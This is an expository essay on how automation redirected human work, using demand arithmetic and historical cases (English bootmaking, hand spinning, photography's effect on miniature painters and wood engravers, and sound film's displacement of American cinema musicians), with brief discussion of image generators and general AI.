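# How Automation Redirected Human Work: Photography, Recorded Music, Calculators, Chess Engines and the Question of General AI

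## The question and how to judge the evidence

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do. Spinning machines, sewing machines and computers all changed what people did for a living, and each time some people feared that they would soon have no work left. Over the last two hundred years that has not happened. Across whole economies, more jobs appeared than disappeared, as Schneider and Vipond (2023) note in *The Past and Future of Work*, although some workers became unemployed or found that their skills had lost their value.

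Artificial intelligence (AI) makes it harder to say whether people displaced by machines will find new work. People moved to new work after earlier machines, but AI might be able to do the new work as well. A power loom could do a weaver's work, but not the clerk's job that the weaver's son found instead. Schneider and Vipond identify the possibility that machines will also do the new work as the central worry of those who expect permanent unemployment, and they add that scholars had begun to take it seriously only in the decade before they wrote.

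A task is a single piece of work within a job, such as stitching the upper of a boot. Machines usually take over tasks before whole jobs, and often they never take over the whole job. Displacement is the loss of work by people whose tasks a machine now does. Redirection is the movement of human work from tasks a machine has taken over to tasks it has not. The incumbents (the people already in the trade when the machine arrives) sometimes make that move themselves, and sometimes stay where they are while newcomers take up the new work. Complementarity occurs when a machine makes the remaining human work more valuable. Early spinning machines did this for handloom weavers, who had more to do once yarn was plentiful.

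General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most or all kinds of mental work, including the new work that people would otherwise move into. Researchers define it differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring them with the kinds of tests psychologists give people. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo says AGI has arrived when computers can do everything that people now do for pay, including physical work through the machines they control. That is a much more demanding standard, since a well-educated adult cannot do most other people's jobs. Restrepo's definition concerns what is feasible, so people might still do some work after AGI arrives because the computing power to replace them would cost too much.

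Two conclusions are at issue. The first is that people will keep meaningful roles as AI becomes more general, because richer customers will want new things and will want a person to provide some of them. The second is that people will gradually lose influence even if some roles remain. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named this process, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as these come to need them less. Both conclusions could be true, because a person can have a job that somebody values and still have very little influence.

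### Three ways work survives a machine

Human work can continue after automation because demand for the product grows as its price falls, because new tasks appear, or because buyers want a person to do the work.

Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 portraits a year. A machine then halves the labour in each portrait, and competition halves the price. The number of workers the trade now needs depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent.

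Suppose the elasticity is 1.5 at every price. It is tempting to say that a 50 per cent price cut therefore raises sales by 75 per cent, but the definition holds only for small changes, and halving a price amounts to a long run of small cuts whose effects compound. The correct multiplier is 2 to the power of 1.5, or about 2.83. Customers now buy some 2,830 portraits. Each takes half the labour it used to, so:

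100 × 2.83 ÷ 2 ≈ 141 workers

The machine has cut the labour in every portrait by half and the trade has grown by two-fifths. Now suppose the elasticity is 0.5. Sales rise by a factor of 2 to the power of 0.5, about 1.41, and the same sum gives:

100 × 1.41 ÷ 2 ≈ 71 workers

The dividing line is an elasticity of exactly 1, where sales double and the trade stays at 100.

All this assumes that the customer gets the whole saving. If the machine's owner keeps half of it, the price falls by only a quarter. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by a factor of about 1.54, and the trade shrinks to 77 people instead of growing to 141, even though the machine and the customers are the same.

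Real elasticities also change over time, so a trade can gain jobs from one machine and lose them to a later one. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, explains why using the example of cloth. Buyers value a first set of clothes highly and curtains less. While cloth is expensive, most of its possible uses cost more than they are worth, so a price cut leads to many new purchases. Once people have the clothes and the curtains, a further cut leads to hardly any. Bessen's estimates, which he calls very rough, put the elasticity for cotton cloth in the United States at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. For cars it fell from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more workers. By 2011, American makers of broadwoven cloth employed 16,000 production workers, down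 from more than 300,000 in 1958, though imports account for some of that decline.

None of this helps workers if the machine does the entire job. Bessen points out that demand for the product then no longer creates demand for people. He also argues that complete replacement has been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, he finds only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But he is counting occupations rather than workers, so an occupation that lost nine-tenths of its workers would still count as surviving.

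New tasks are the second source of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) describes a displacement effect, as machines take tasks from people, and a reinstatement effect, as new tasks appear in which people have an advantage. The best-known measurement comes from the economist David Autor and three co-authors, who summarise it in Microeconomic Insights' *The race between automation and new work*. They looked for new job titles in the reference volumes that US Census Bureau staff used to classify people's descriptions of their jobs. They estimate that slightly over 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in job specialties that had appeared since 1940. They based this on the share of new titles in each occupation, not a count of workers, so if a third of an occupation's titles were new, they took a third of its workers to be doing new work.

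The same authors also matched patents to occupations, and this result seems to matter more for the question about AI. New job titles went together with technologies that extended what workers in an occupation could do, but not with technologies that could replace those workers. New work seems to come from the first kind of technology and from growing demand, so it is a mistake to assume that automation reliably produces it. Microeconomic Insights also reports that automation has eroded demand for labour more strongly since 1980 than in the four decades before, with no matching increase in the demand created by technologies that extend what workers can do.

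That leaves human-valued work, which buyers want partly because a person does it, so that an equal machine product is not a full substitute. *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, Adam Ozimek's essay for the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), gives waiters as an example. Restaurants have had tablets that take orders and payments since 2013, and the United States still has 1.9 million waiters. The tablets do not carry plates, however, so the example is weaker evidence than Ozimek suggests. *What will be scarce?*, by Alex Imas, reports a study in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a print of human-made art, but only 21 per cent when AI had made the art, apparently because bidders felt that AI work could always be reproduced. This is good evidence that people value having things others cannot have, at least in art, but it does not show how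 many people could make a living from that taste. Restrepo doubts that such tastes would last if a machine were much better at the job, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best available treatment because it lacked a human touch.

General AI would affect these sources of work very unevenly. If a machine can do the whole job, extra customers mean extra work for the machine. If it can learn new tasks as fast as they appear, those go to the machine too, unless computing power is too scarce to spend on everything (the argument from comparative advantage). A preference for having a person do the work does not depend on the machine being unable to do it, which is why much of the optimism about general AI rests on that preference.

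### What to ask of each case

The portrait arithmetic gives the number of jobs but not who holds them. A trade can keep as many jobs as before while many of the people who depended on it do badly. So the first question about any case is whether the same people moved into the new work or newcomers filled it.

English bootmaking shows why. In the late 1850s manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy leather, and workers with the new equipment could produce more than four times as much as those without. The number of bootmakers fell only slightly, from about 220,000 in 1851 to about 213,000 in 1911, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics. Those totals hide a much larger change. The economic historian Hillary Vipond studied more than 170 million individual census records, and Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) reprints her summary. Some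 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones emerged. Craftsmen rarely lost their work, but young men stopped entering the craft. Nearly half of the new jobs were in just two counties, Northamptonshire and Leicestershire, whereas the old bootmakers had worked all over England.

The next question is how long the change took, which may have been decisive in bootmaking. The change there took sixty years, long enough for a man to finish his working life at the bench while his son went into other work. Vipond told Platypus Economics that she thinks the slow pace did much to protect the older workers, and that a faster change might be harsher. Schneider and Vipond point out that the full effects of a technology, including those on the next generation, show up only over the long run. The outcome of a case that is only a few years old cannot yet be known, however good or bad it looks.

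It also matters whose pay is measured, because average pay in a trade can double while most of the people who used to work in it no longer earn anything from it. Before the factories, women and children spun at home on a wheel. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, put factory spinners' pay in the 1790s at about twice the average that hand spinners had earned over the century. But at first there were far fewer factory jobs than there had been hand-spinning jobs, and they were out of reach for women who had spun in cottages far from the rivers that powered the mills.

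The last question is who controlled the machine. Hand spinners could leave the wheel at harvest and come back to it in winter. In the factory they had little or no control over the pace of work, and Humphries and Schneider note that masters were drawn to machinery partly because they wanted closer oversight. Whoever owns the machine also has some power over how much of the saving reaches customers, and that share made the difference between 141 portrait-makers and 77.

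### Why the famous cases can mislead

People tell stories about how painters, musicians and chess players coped with machines partly because those occupations survived. A trade that disappeared has nobody left to tell its story, so a collection of well-known examples of automation is likely to include too many survivors.

Hand spinning is the best illustration because it was a huge occupation that most people writing about technology and jobs leave out. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that it occupied about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 per cent of Britain's population, nearly all of them women. Machines eliminated it over the next few decades. By 1851 the textile factory jobs that the new machines had directly created employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. When the Poor Law Commissioners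 surveyed parishes in the 1830s, 34 per cent of the 1,563 that replied had little or only irregular work for women, and 14 per cent had none. Some mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked.

Britain had no unemployment statistics in those years, so Schneider pieced this together from more than 200 written sources, and he cannot say exactly how many women were left without work. Demand for farm labour was falling in grain-growing areas at the same time, which must account for some of the distress. He also grants that the case is unusual, both in its size and in the speed of the machines, which raised output per worker more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Still, an account of how machines usually affect workers seems incomplete if it leaves out an event of that size.

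Survival only partly explains why it dropped out of the story. Schneider adds that historians played down women's work, which left fewer records, and that some assumed the women had given up paid work because they preferred to be at home. With such cases missing, success in painting or chess can show that redirection is possible and how it came about, but is very little evidence of how often it happens. Judging that would require looking at the trades that failed as well. Schneider and his colleague Jonathan Jayes have begun finding more cases of job-replacing technology, some of which also led to long-term unemployment.

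## Photography, painters and engravers

### What the first photographs could and could not do

The French government made Louis Daguerre's photographic process public in August 1839. The operator held a silver-coated copper plate over iodine until its surface became sensitive to light, exposed it in a camera, brought out the image with mercury vapour and washed off the remaining light-sensitive coating. The resulting picture, called a daguerreotype, was small and very sharp.

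The daguerreotype had no colour. It also had no negative, so anyone who wanted copies had to photograph the plate again or pay an engraver to copy it. At first an exposure took minutes in strong light, far less than the eight hours Gernsheim gives in *Creative Photography* (1962) for the world's first photograph, taken by Nicéphore Niépce from his workroom window in 1826. In the early 1840s better lenses and more sensitive plates cut a sitting to less than a minute, which made portrait studios practical.

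Some people saw a threat to painters at once. A Dutch periodical printed a letter in 1839 warning that "sunlight itself is elevated to the rank of drawing master", according to PetaPixel's *If AI is Killing Photography, Does That Mean Photography Killed Painting?* (2022). But the camera threatened some painters much more than others. Gernsheim points out that a photographer can depict only things that exist, while a painter can work from memory and imagination. A painter of battles or saints therefore had little to fear from a daguerreotype. Portrait painters were more exposed, because their subjects were real people who would come to a studio and keep still, and most of them wanted an accurate likeness.

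The miniature was the kind of portrait closest to a daguerreotype. It was tiny, usually in watercolour, and people carried it or gave it as a token of love. Lester, in *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting*, compares its use to that of photographs today, and mentions royal marriage negotiations that went ahead only after somebody had studied a miniature of the bride. Apart from its lack of colour, a small grey daguerreotype plate was a much better substitute for a miniature than for a large, coloured oil portrait that hung on a wall.

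Photographers also worked far faster. A collector's essay, *miniatures and photograph* (2007), compares one photographer's claim of 5,500 likenesses a year with the fewer than 100 that most miniature painters produced. At that ratio, sales of small portraits would have had to grow 55-fold for photography to employ as many people as miniature painting had.

### Miniature painters

According to a widely repeated count, the Royal Academy's annual exhibition in London showed more than 300 miniatures in 1830 and only 33 in 1870. The first number is plausible, since Quennell's *The English Miniature* (1982), a review of a scholarly history of the same name, reports over 200 miniatures by some thirty artists at the 1838 exhibition. The second fits Lester's statement that miniatures had become rare there by the late 1850s. If both 200 and 33 are right, the number fell by more than four-fifths in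 thirty-two years. Exhibition counts are only a rough guide to the trade, however, because they depend on what artists submitted and what the Academy accepted, and they leave out artists who worked for ordinary customers and never exhibited.

According to Quennell, miniatures began to lose their popular appeal only in the 1860s, slightly later than Lester's account suggests. By either account, British miniaturists had some fifteen or twenty years between Daguerre's announcement and the worst of the decline, and the law is one likely reason for the delay.

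France gave the daguerreotype free to the world, but Daguerre had already patented it in England. A licence cost about £200, which Jay (1982), a historian of photography, equates to six years' wages for a semi-skilled worker. The main alternative was the calotype, a paper process patented by the English inventor William Henry Fox Talbot, who sued unlicensed photographers. When Frederick Scott Archer published a better process on glass in 1851 and charged nothing for it, Talbot claimed that his patent covered that too. Silvester Laroche, a London studio owner, fought the claim and won in December 1854. The number of photographers in England and Wales rose from 51 in the 1851 census, when the United States had nearly 700, to 2,957 by 1861.

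Miniatures disappeared from the Academy in roughly the same years, so the patents seem to have protected the painters. They did so by accident, since Talbot wanted licence fees and had no interest in saving miniaturists. This shows that a machine's owner can affect how fast workers are displaced as well as who gets the money.

Many miniaturists then found work tinting photographs by hand, because photographs had no colour and miniaturists knew how to apply it. The Royal Collection has a likeness of Princess Beatrice from about 1857, less than four centimetres across, in watercolour over a photograph. Royal Collection Trust's *Princess Beatrice (1857-1944)* describes it as similar in presentation to the hand-coloured miniatures that her parents owned, and adds that photographs, particularly hand-coloured ones, came to replace painted miniatures in these years.

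In this case the miniaturists themselves moved to the new work of colouring photographs, but the move was probably not a good one for most of them. Lester writes that they "were forced to make a living" this way. They may have resented it because a miniaturist had arranged the sitter, caught the likeness and sold the finished object, while a colourist added the last layer to a picture somebody else had made. The camera had already done the part that used to distinguish a good miniaturist from a bad one.

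Some painters, mostly those with rich customers, kept working without tinting photographs. Kenneth MacLeay's career suffered from photography but recovered after Queen Victoria noticed his work in 1864, according to Royal Collection Trust's *Portrait Miniatures*. The American John Henry Brown stayed in business by making his miniatures look more like photographs, which suggests that customers had begun to judge likenesses against photographs. Alfred Tidey, who had started in 1831, predicted the art's decline in about 1845, but Sussex PhotoHistory's *Portraiture in Sussex* lists him as active until 1881.

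Other artists took up the camera. Gernsheim says that British and French photography was the best in Europe because of its cultivated amateurs, and that former painters were by far the largest group among them. He names seven, including David Octavius Hill and Gustave Le Gray. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Gernsheim chose photographers whose work he admired and so left out painters who opened an ordinary studio and failed. His list also includes surgeons, lawyers and an actor. Hill himself went back to painting after his partner Robert Adamson died in 1848, although his reputation now rests entirely on the 1,500 or so photographs they made together in four and a half years.

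The miniature eventually came back on a very small scale. In 1863 the South Kensington Museum put on a large exhibition that its director hoped would revive the art, but it failed. A Society of Miniature Painters, founded in 1896, did better. Few of its recruits can have been displaced miniaturists returning to their trade, since those painters would have been old by then. At least six miniaturists worked in Sussex between 1887 and 1912, and four of them, Winifred Thacker, Edytha Goodwin, Lilian Hacker and Isabel Haddan, were born in 1870 or later, when the old trade had already collapsed. The society still holds an annual exhibition of about 700 works, and Lester puts the price of a portrait by one of its leading members at nearly £2,000. People buy these miniatures partly because they are painted by hand, which was not why most people bought one in 1830.

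### Painters as a whole

Miniaturists were only one branch of painting, and the profession as a whole grew. The table compares England and Wales in 1861 and 1881. The 1861 figures come from Ditto Books' *Alphabetical and classified arrangement of the occupations of the males and females*, except the figure for photographers, which comes from Jay. The 1881 figures come from Vision of Britain's *1881 Census of England and Wales*. The table includes architects and actors for comparison because no machine had taken over their main work.

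| Occupation | 1861 | 1881 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artist-painters, men | 4,637 | 6,082 | +31% |
| Artist-painters, women | 853 | 1,880 | +120% |
| All artist-painters | 5,490 | 7,962 | +45% |
| All photographers | 2,957 | 6,661 | +125% |
| Architects | 3,843 | 6,898 | +79% |
| Actors and actresses | 2,202 | 4,565 | +107% |

The population grew by about 29 per cent over the same twenty years, so there were more painters per head after two decades of cheap photography than before. This counts against the view that the camera destroyed painting as an occupation.

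Photography may still have harmed painters despite this growth. The number of men calling themselves painters rose only slightly faster than the population, while women, who entered the profession unusually fast, account for 1,027 of the 2,472 additional painters. The numbers of architects and actors increased far faster. A richer Britain was spending more on buildings and entertainment, and presumably on pictures too, so painting would quite possibly have kept pace if photographers had not taken so much of the portrait business. The census cannot settle this. It also doesn't record incomes, so a painter who sold one picture a year counts the same as a rich one.

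An earlier starting point would be useful, because cameras had already been in use for years by 1861. Vision of Britain's *1841 Census of Great Britain, Occupations* lists 4,337 artists, but that figure includes Scotland and uses a different heading, so it does not belong in the same series. As a rough comparison, though, there were fewer artists of all kinds in Great Britain in 1841, not just miniaturists, than photographers in England and Wales alone forty years later. Making likenesses therefore employed many more people after the camera arrived than before.

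Most of the new jobs must have gone to newcomers. There were not enough miniaturists to fill them, and many of those who did had never been able to enter the old trade on equal terms. Women were 6 per cent of photographers in 1861 and 20 per cent in 1881. Jay argues that these were real photographers, since the census listed studio assistants under other headings and women commonly owned studios or operated cameras in large ones. (He also concedes that some other studio workers probably slipped into the totals.)

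Photographers soon faced a new machine too. In 1888 George Eastman began selling the Kodak, a hand-held camera that customers posted back to the factory for developing, and amateurs could now take their own pictures. The number of professional photographers still grew, from about 10,500 in 1891 (estimated from Jay's percentages) to 14,999 in 1901, but it rose only another 13 per cent over the next ten years.

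The Dutch evidence is more encouraging than the British. The photography historian Hans Rooseboom searched for nineteenth-century Dutch painters whom photography had displaced and found only one case, according to PetaPixel. In 1874, a writer described a recently deceased portrait painter who had ended up close to poverty, and listed his marriage and large number of children first among the causes.

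This need not contradict the story of the British miniaturists. Quennell calls the miniature a "peculiarly English art", with a continuous school that no other European country could match, so the Netherlands had much less of the work that the camera took over most easily. Exhibition catalogues also show a fall in output whatever became of the artists, whereas a search for reports of ruined painters will miss a miniaturist who took up tinting, or a young man who saw photographers' studios opening and never trained as a painter. Still, if photography had impoverished large numbers of Dutch painters, somebody would probably have complained about it in print more than once.

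### Did photography push painting away from realism?

According to the popular account, once cameras could record the visible world, painters gave up recording it and moved to colour, feeling and finally abstraction, which cameras could not capture. If true, this would be the most impressive redirection in the history of automation, because the painters themselves would have invented a new kind of work.

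The idea that photography pushed painters away from realism has some support. Gernsheim held that realistic painting could not compete with photography, and that painters gradually stopped representing appearances. The critic R. H. Wilenski, whom he quotes and mostly disagrees with, thought painting could win only if artists left dramatic, sentimental and descriptive subjects to the camera. The Impressionists' work also fits this idea, since they put so much effort into colour in the 1870s, when photographs had none.

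The dates are a problem, though. By Gernsheim's own account, painting at first became more naturalistic as painters tried to compete, and the general move away from depicting appearances came only after the First World War, eighty years after the daguerreotype. Painters who lost customers to photography studios in 1858 did not turn to Cubism, and nobody who had made a living from portraits in 1839 was still alive when Cubism began.

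For decades, realism paid better than the new styles, which is a bigger problem for the claim that photography drove painters out of realism by taking their buyers. John Everett Millais, a realist, was making £40,000 a year while Van Gogh, Gauguin and Cézanne could not sell their pictures. The American portraitist John Singer Sargent received a thousand guineas for a group portrait of officers, and Gernsheim complained that a one-guinea photograph would have recorded them better. The buyers evidently wanted something besides a record of the officers' faces. This is good evidence that human-valued work can survive a cheaper and more accurate machine, though Sargent was one of the most fashionable painters alive, and his buyers were also paying for a good deal of prestige.

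Photography changed how painters saw. McCouat points out in *Early influences of photography* that the camera's supposedly objective image often differed from what people perceive, partly because a photograph can be in focus over a much wider area than the eye takes in at once. Degas, Toulouse-Lautrec and Sickert all learned from photographs, which Gernsheim says gave them a new kind of vision. Some of this influence also made painting more accurate. Nineteenth-century painters showed galloping horses with their front legs stretched forward and their hind legs stretched back, like a rocking horse's, until photographs made the pose look ridiculous.

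Other developments were changing painting too. Metal paint tubes, which appeared in 1841, made it much easier to work in oils outdoors, and chemists were supplying brighter pigments. Japanese prints reached Europe in quantity from the 1850s, and painters saw in them how much they could do with flat colour. Private dealers gave artists a way to sell work that official exhibitions had rejected. J. M. W. Turner was already painting ships and buildings as hazy light in the 1830s, before the daguerreotype appeared. Photography probably made accuracy less prestigious and so made abstraction easier to defend, but the evidence that it forced painters into abstraction economically is weak.

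### Wood engravers

Engravers made the printed pictures in books, magazines and newspapers, and there were a lot of them. The 1841 census of Great Britain found 5,221 engravers of all branches, more than its total for artists. (The 1881 census counted 2,265 under the narrower heading of "engraver (artist)", which is not evidence of a fall.)

Engravers and lithographers went on producing portraits, views and news scenes in great numbers after photography arrived, because nobody could put a photograph on a press and print it in ink. Rooseboom, in *Grafiek naar vroege foto's, 1839-1870*, a study of prints made after early photographs, warns against assuming that photography hurt them as early as it hurt the miniaturists. An engraver had to copy a photograph before it could appear in a magazine. For about forty years, the camera gave engravers more to copy, much as the early spinning machines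 had given handloom weavers more yarn.

Wood engraving suited the illustrated press because a wooden block could sit in the same frame as the type and print along with it. An artist drew on the polished end grain of a piece of boxwood, and the engraver cut away everything that should stay white. The press could print only solid ink, not grey, so the most skilled part of the engraver's job was devising patterns of fine lines that would look like soft grey shadows from reading distance.

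Two processes removed the need for an engraver to copy the picture by hand. The line block was used for pen drawings, which contain no grey. A technician photographed the drawing, printed the negative onto a zinc plate with a light-sensitive coating, and let acid eat away the bare metal, leaving the drawn lines raised to take the ink. The halftone was used for pictures with shades of grey. The technician photographed the picture through a glass screen ruled with a fine grid, which broke the image into dots, large where the picture was dark and small where it was light. Acid then turned the dots into a printing surface. The screen automatically converted shades of grey into marks that could be printed, which the engraver had done by judgement, and the result was closer to the original.

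Line blocks spread before halftones, which became good enough for quality magazines around 1890, when accurately ruled screens came on the market. According to the press historian Frank Luther Mott, a full-page wood engraving in a leading American magazine cost up to $300, and a halftone cost under $20. By about 1900 the big illustrated magazines had largely stopped using wood engravers, although makers of trade catalogues, who wanted crisp pictures of machinery, kept some on longer.

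This change was much faster than the one in English bootmaking. A boy who completed a seven-year apprenticeship in wood engraving in 1885 might have used his training for ten years.

Some engravers, like the miniaturists before them, found work on the machine's output. Early halftones often looked flat, so publishers paid engravers to cut brighter highlights into the metal by hand, and several American magazines printed the engravers' names beside the pictures. This work depended on a defect that manufacturers had good reason to fix, and it dwindled as the screens and etching improved. Other engravers changed trades. Paul Martin, who appears in Gernsheim's list of notable photographers, trained as a wood engraver in London and turned to photography full time in 1899. He is remembered because he was exceptionally good at it, and the occupation he entered already had nearly 15,000 people. A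 very few engravers, such as Timothy Cole in the United States, were well enough known to keep engraving copies of Old Master paintings for magazine readers into the twentieth century.

Wood engraving then revived as an art. In 1920 a group of artists in London, among them Gwen Raverat, Robert Gibbings and Eric Gill, founded the Society of Wood Engravers. They designed their own pictures and cut their own blocks, whereas most Victorian engravers had reproduced other people's drawings. As with the miniature, the tools and techniques survived among a small number of newcomers who sold their work as art, and the old trade's ordinary workers did not benefit.

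### Illustrators and photographers since image generators

Image generators, AI programs that produce a picture from a written description, came into wide use in 2022. They lack the limits of the 1839 camera that left so much work for artists. They produce colour, can show things that never existed, and make pictures that are ready to publish. They therefore threaten work that the camera did not, such as painting an imaginary castle for a book cover.

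The clearest measurements come from online marketplaces. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) studied job advertisements on a large freelancing platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They compared types of work that AI could plausibly do with types that depended more on manual skills. After image generators appeared, advertisements for image-making jobs fell by 17 per cent relative to the comparison group. This figure applies to small, one-off commissions, where customers have little reason to care who made the picture. Staff illustrators and well-known artists may have fared differently. The data also stop in the summer of 2023, when the generators were much worse than they are now, so they may understate the later effect, just as a study of English miniaturists ending in 1841 would have found hardly any effect from photography.

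*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied a large marketplace for ready-made images that began to admit AI-generated ones. More pictures went on sale and customers bought more of them, while the number of sellers working without AI fell. Something similar happened to portraits after 1854, when the market grew and buyers benefited, but most of the growth went to people using the new method. But a Victorian studio needed a camera operator for every sitting, so a boom in portraits meant thousands of jobs, whereas one person with an image generator can produce hundreds of pictures in a day, so a boom in pictures need not create many jobs.

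Surveys suggest that established professionals are losing work too. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26 per cent of illustrators said they had lost work to generative AI. Britain's Association of Photographers reported that the share of its respondents who had lost work rose from 30 per cent in September 2024 to 58 per cent in February 2025. The true shares may well be lower, because people who have lost work are more likely to answer such surveys and photographers cannot always know why a client stopped hiring them. These problems do not explain the near doubling in five months as easily, unless the second survey drew a much angrier group than the first.

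## Recorded music and working musicians

### From the pit to the studio

Photography gave wood engravers about forty years of extra work before replacing them, and film did much the same to theatre musicians in less time. Silent films needed music, and as cinemas spread across the United States the number of theatre musicians rose tenfold, according to Leiter's *The Musicians and Petrillo* (1953). By 1926 about 22,000 played in the pits, some as solo organists and others in orchestras of nearly symphonic size.

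Recording was about half a century old when sound film arrived in the late 1920s, and until then it had done musicians little harm. Live entertainment grew alongside the record industry for the first two decades of the twentieth century, as Brooks (1997) notes in a review of *Stage to Studio*, James Kraft's history of American musicians and recording. Early records were too quiet and crude to fill a theatre, and nobody could keep one synchronized with a film for long. In the mid-1920s engineers solved both problems. Microphones and electrical amplifiers made recordings louder and clearer. Warner Brothers' Vitaphone system, shown in New York in 1926, linked a turntable to the projector to keep sound and picture synchronized. In 1927 Fox's Movietone put the sound on the film itself.

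An orchestra could now play a score once in a studio, and every cinema with the equipment could use that performance. After the success of Warner's *The Jazz Singer* in October 1927, the other studios adopted sound too. About 2,000 American theatres could show sound films by the spring of 1929.

Cinema owners had a strong financial reason to replace orchestras with recorded sound. TIME's *Music* (1929) put the wages of a small orchestra, fifteen players at $60 a week each, at $46,800 a year. Sound equipment cost $9,000 for a theatre of about 1,000 seats and up to $15,500 for the largest theatres. Even the most expensive equipment would save its purchase price in wages in about seventeen weeks, leaving aside running costs.

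Growing demand for films did not help cinema musicians. Weekly cinema attendance in the United States rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to Allegro's *Music History* (2010), an article in the New York musicians' union magazine. But recorded sound did the pit orchestra's entire job, so cinemas served the extra customers by playing the same recordings more often.

The studios did create some new jobs for players. Estimates of the demand were 150 to 175 musicians a week (TIME), about 200 (Leiter) and 300 (the union's advertisements). These jobs paid around $500 a week, eight times the theatre wage, but they went to the best players, and the average pit musician could not do the work. Hundreds travelled to Los Angeles anyway. Most went home disappointed, some on borrowed money, and the union eventually let its Los Angeles branch bar newcomers from film work. Jobs in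 symphony orchestras were also hard to get. In 1926 orchestra managers had struggled to hire good players away from theatres, but three years later they had twenty applicants for every vacancy.

Sound film benefited some other workers. Songwriters went to Hollywood on well-paid contracts, and many cinemas replaced one projectionist and a boy with two licensed men. But *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film, points out that the new projectionists were not former pit musicians. The musicians' and projectionists' unions had no arrangement for moving people from one job to the other. The projectionists' gains were also brief. Equipment soon became easier to run, and in New York they accepted a 25 per cent pay cut over two years.

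### How many musicians lost their jobs

Contemporary estimates of how many musicians in the United States lost work to talking films run from 350 to 140,000. Joseph Weber, president of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), gave the low figure in August 1928, when the union had renegotiated half of its 300 contracts. The high figure comes from the headline of the Auckland Star's *Talkie Victims* (1930), "140,000 musicians idle". According to the article itself, delegates representing 140,000 musicians were meeting to discuss the crisis. That was nearly the whole membership of the AFM, including many who were still working and many more who played only in the evenings after another job.

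TIME's figure of 35,000, from May 1929, cannot be right for theatre musicians either, because theatres had never employed that many. A breakaway New York group made the same claim that year, while the AFM counted 3,000, according to *Labor Troubles*, a history of film industry disputes in those years. By the autumn, Weber put the figure at 10,000.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics produced a more careful count in August 1931, which *The Birth of the Talkies* reprints. It estimated that theatres had employed about 20,000 musicians in 1928 and that 9,885 of them lost their jobs in the two years when sound spread fastest. In New York City the number employed fell from 3,200 to 1,500. Leiter gives 4,100 theatre musicians for 1934, so about 18,000 of the 22,000 jobs disappeared in eight years. In *Stage to Studio*, Kraft estimates the loss at around 20,000 people. The 1930 census is less useful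 because its total of about 165,000 combines performers with music teachers, and because it recorded people under their usual occupation whether or not they had work.

Sound film must have caused most of the job losses among cinema musicians, although the Great Depression, which began in 1929, also contributed. Theatres were dismissing orchestras while attendance was rising, and they did not rehire them when the economy recovered. About 4,000 American cinemas had once employed musicians, but only 458 did in 1950.

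British figures are less complete. The Minister of Labour told Parliament that 4,478 people were registered as unemployed musicians in June 1931 (Hansard, 1931). She could not say how many had lost work because of sound films, and doubted that her department could find a figure from before the films arrived. Izod's *Screen Tests* gives earlier figures for Scotland. The musicians' union there recorded 70 unemployed players in September 1929, when 14 Scottish cinemas had sound, and between 480 and 500 a year later, when only 27 still lacked it. Scotland had about a ninth of Britain's population, so the same rate across Britain would have meant roughly 4,500 unemployed musicians, close to the minister's number. Both counts leave out musicians who had already moved to other work, so the loss of jobs was larger than they show.

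Scottish cinemas had finished the change by January 1931, less than a year and a half after that first count. English bootmakers had sixty years, long enough for their sons to choose other trades, but musicians had to find new work themselves. The American investigators described a musician of 56 who was living off savings that he expected to run out that winter. He knew no other trade, and both his sons were musicians too. Another, a cinema pianist, had sat a civil service examination to become a translator. Teaching was the obvious alternative, but Izod notes that the lack of openings in the profession had made teachers plentiful and ambitious pupils scarce. Radio and the gramophone had also made learning an instrument less attractive to amateurs.

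### Strikes and the campaign against canned music

The AFM began by defending its contracts. In 1927 musicians in St Louis won seven weeks' full pay for sitting out a run of sound films. One of the city's cinemas later kept seven players on weekly wages to perform for about ninety seconds at each show. At the Strand in Akron, Ohio, the orchestra had to stay in the pit for three hours on a weekday to play for fifteen minutes. Elsewhere owners bought out the contracts, which amounted to severance pay.

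These deals lasted only as long as the contracts did. In the summer of 1928 musicians struck in Des Moines and Omaha, and 700 picketed in Chicago that September. A cinema near St Louis was bombed and three in Seattle were dynamited. The St Louis branch, which had fought hardest, settled for five players per theatre, lower wages and a one-year contract. By 1931 Weber admitted that his members could no longer close a single theatre by refusing to work. A cinema with sound equipment didn't need an orchestra to open but still needed a projectionist, and *Labor Troubles* notes that the projectionists' union became much more powerful in the same years.

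Weber then appealed to the public. He thought that a union that opposed technical progress would destroy itself, and that audiences would tire of "canned music", as the AFM called it. From late 1929 the union bought advertisements in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines. They showed a robot plucking a harp while a dog howled, feeding instruments through a meat grinder, and courting an unwilling muse. Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* puts the spending at over $500,000, while Leiter estimates that the whole campaign cost nearly a million dollars over two years.

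More than three million people posted a coupon to join the union's Music Defense League. This may have slowed the dismissals slightly, but it did not stop them. Joining was free and committed nobody to anything, and people who missed the orchestra could still enjoy the film. The union had shown that many people liked live music, but it needed people who would stay at home without it. Branches in more than 120 cities also organised a Living Music Day, when their members played free in local shops, but few wanted to repeat it.

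New York musicians tried again in 1936 and 1937 with mass pickets, a boycott of cinemas without orchestras, and a sit-in by 200 members at the RKO Palace. They won no lasting jobs and called off the strike in July 1937.

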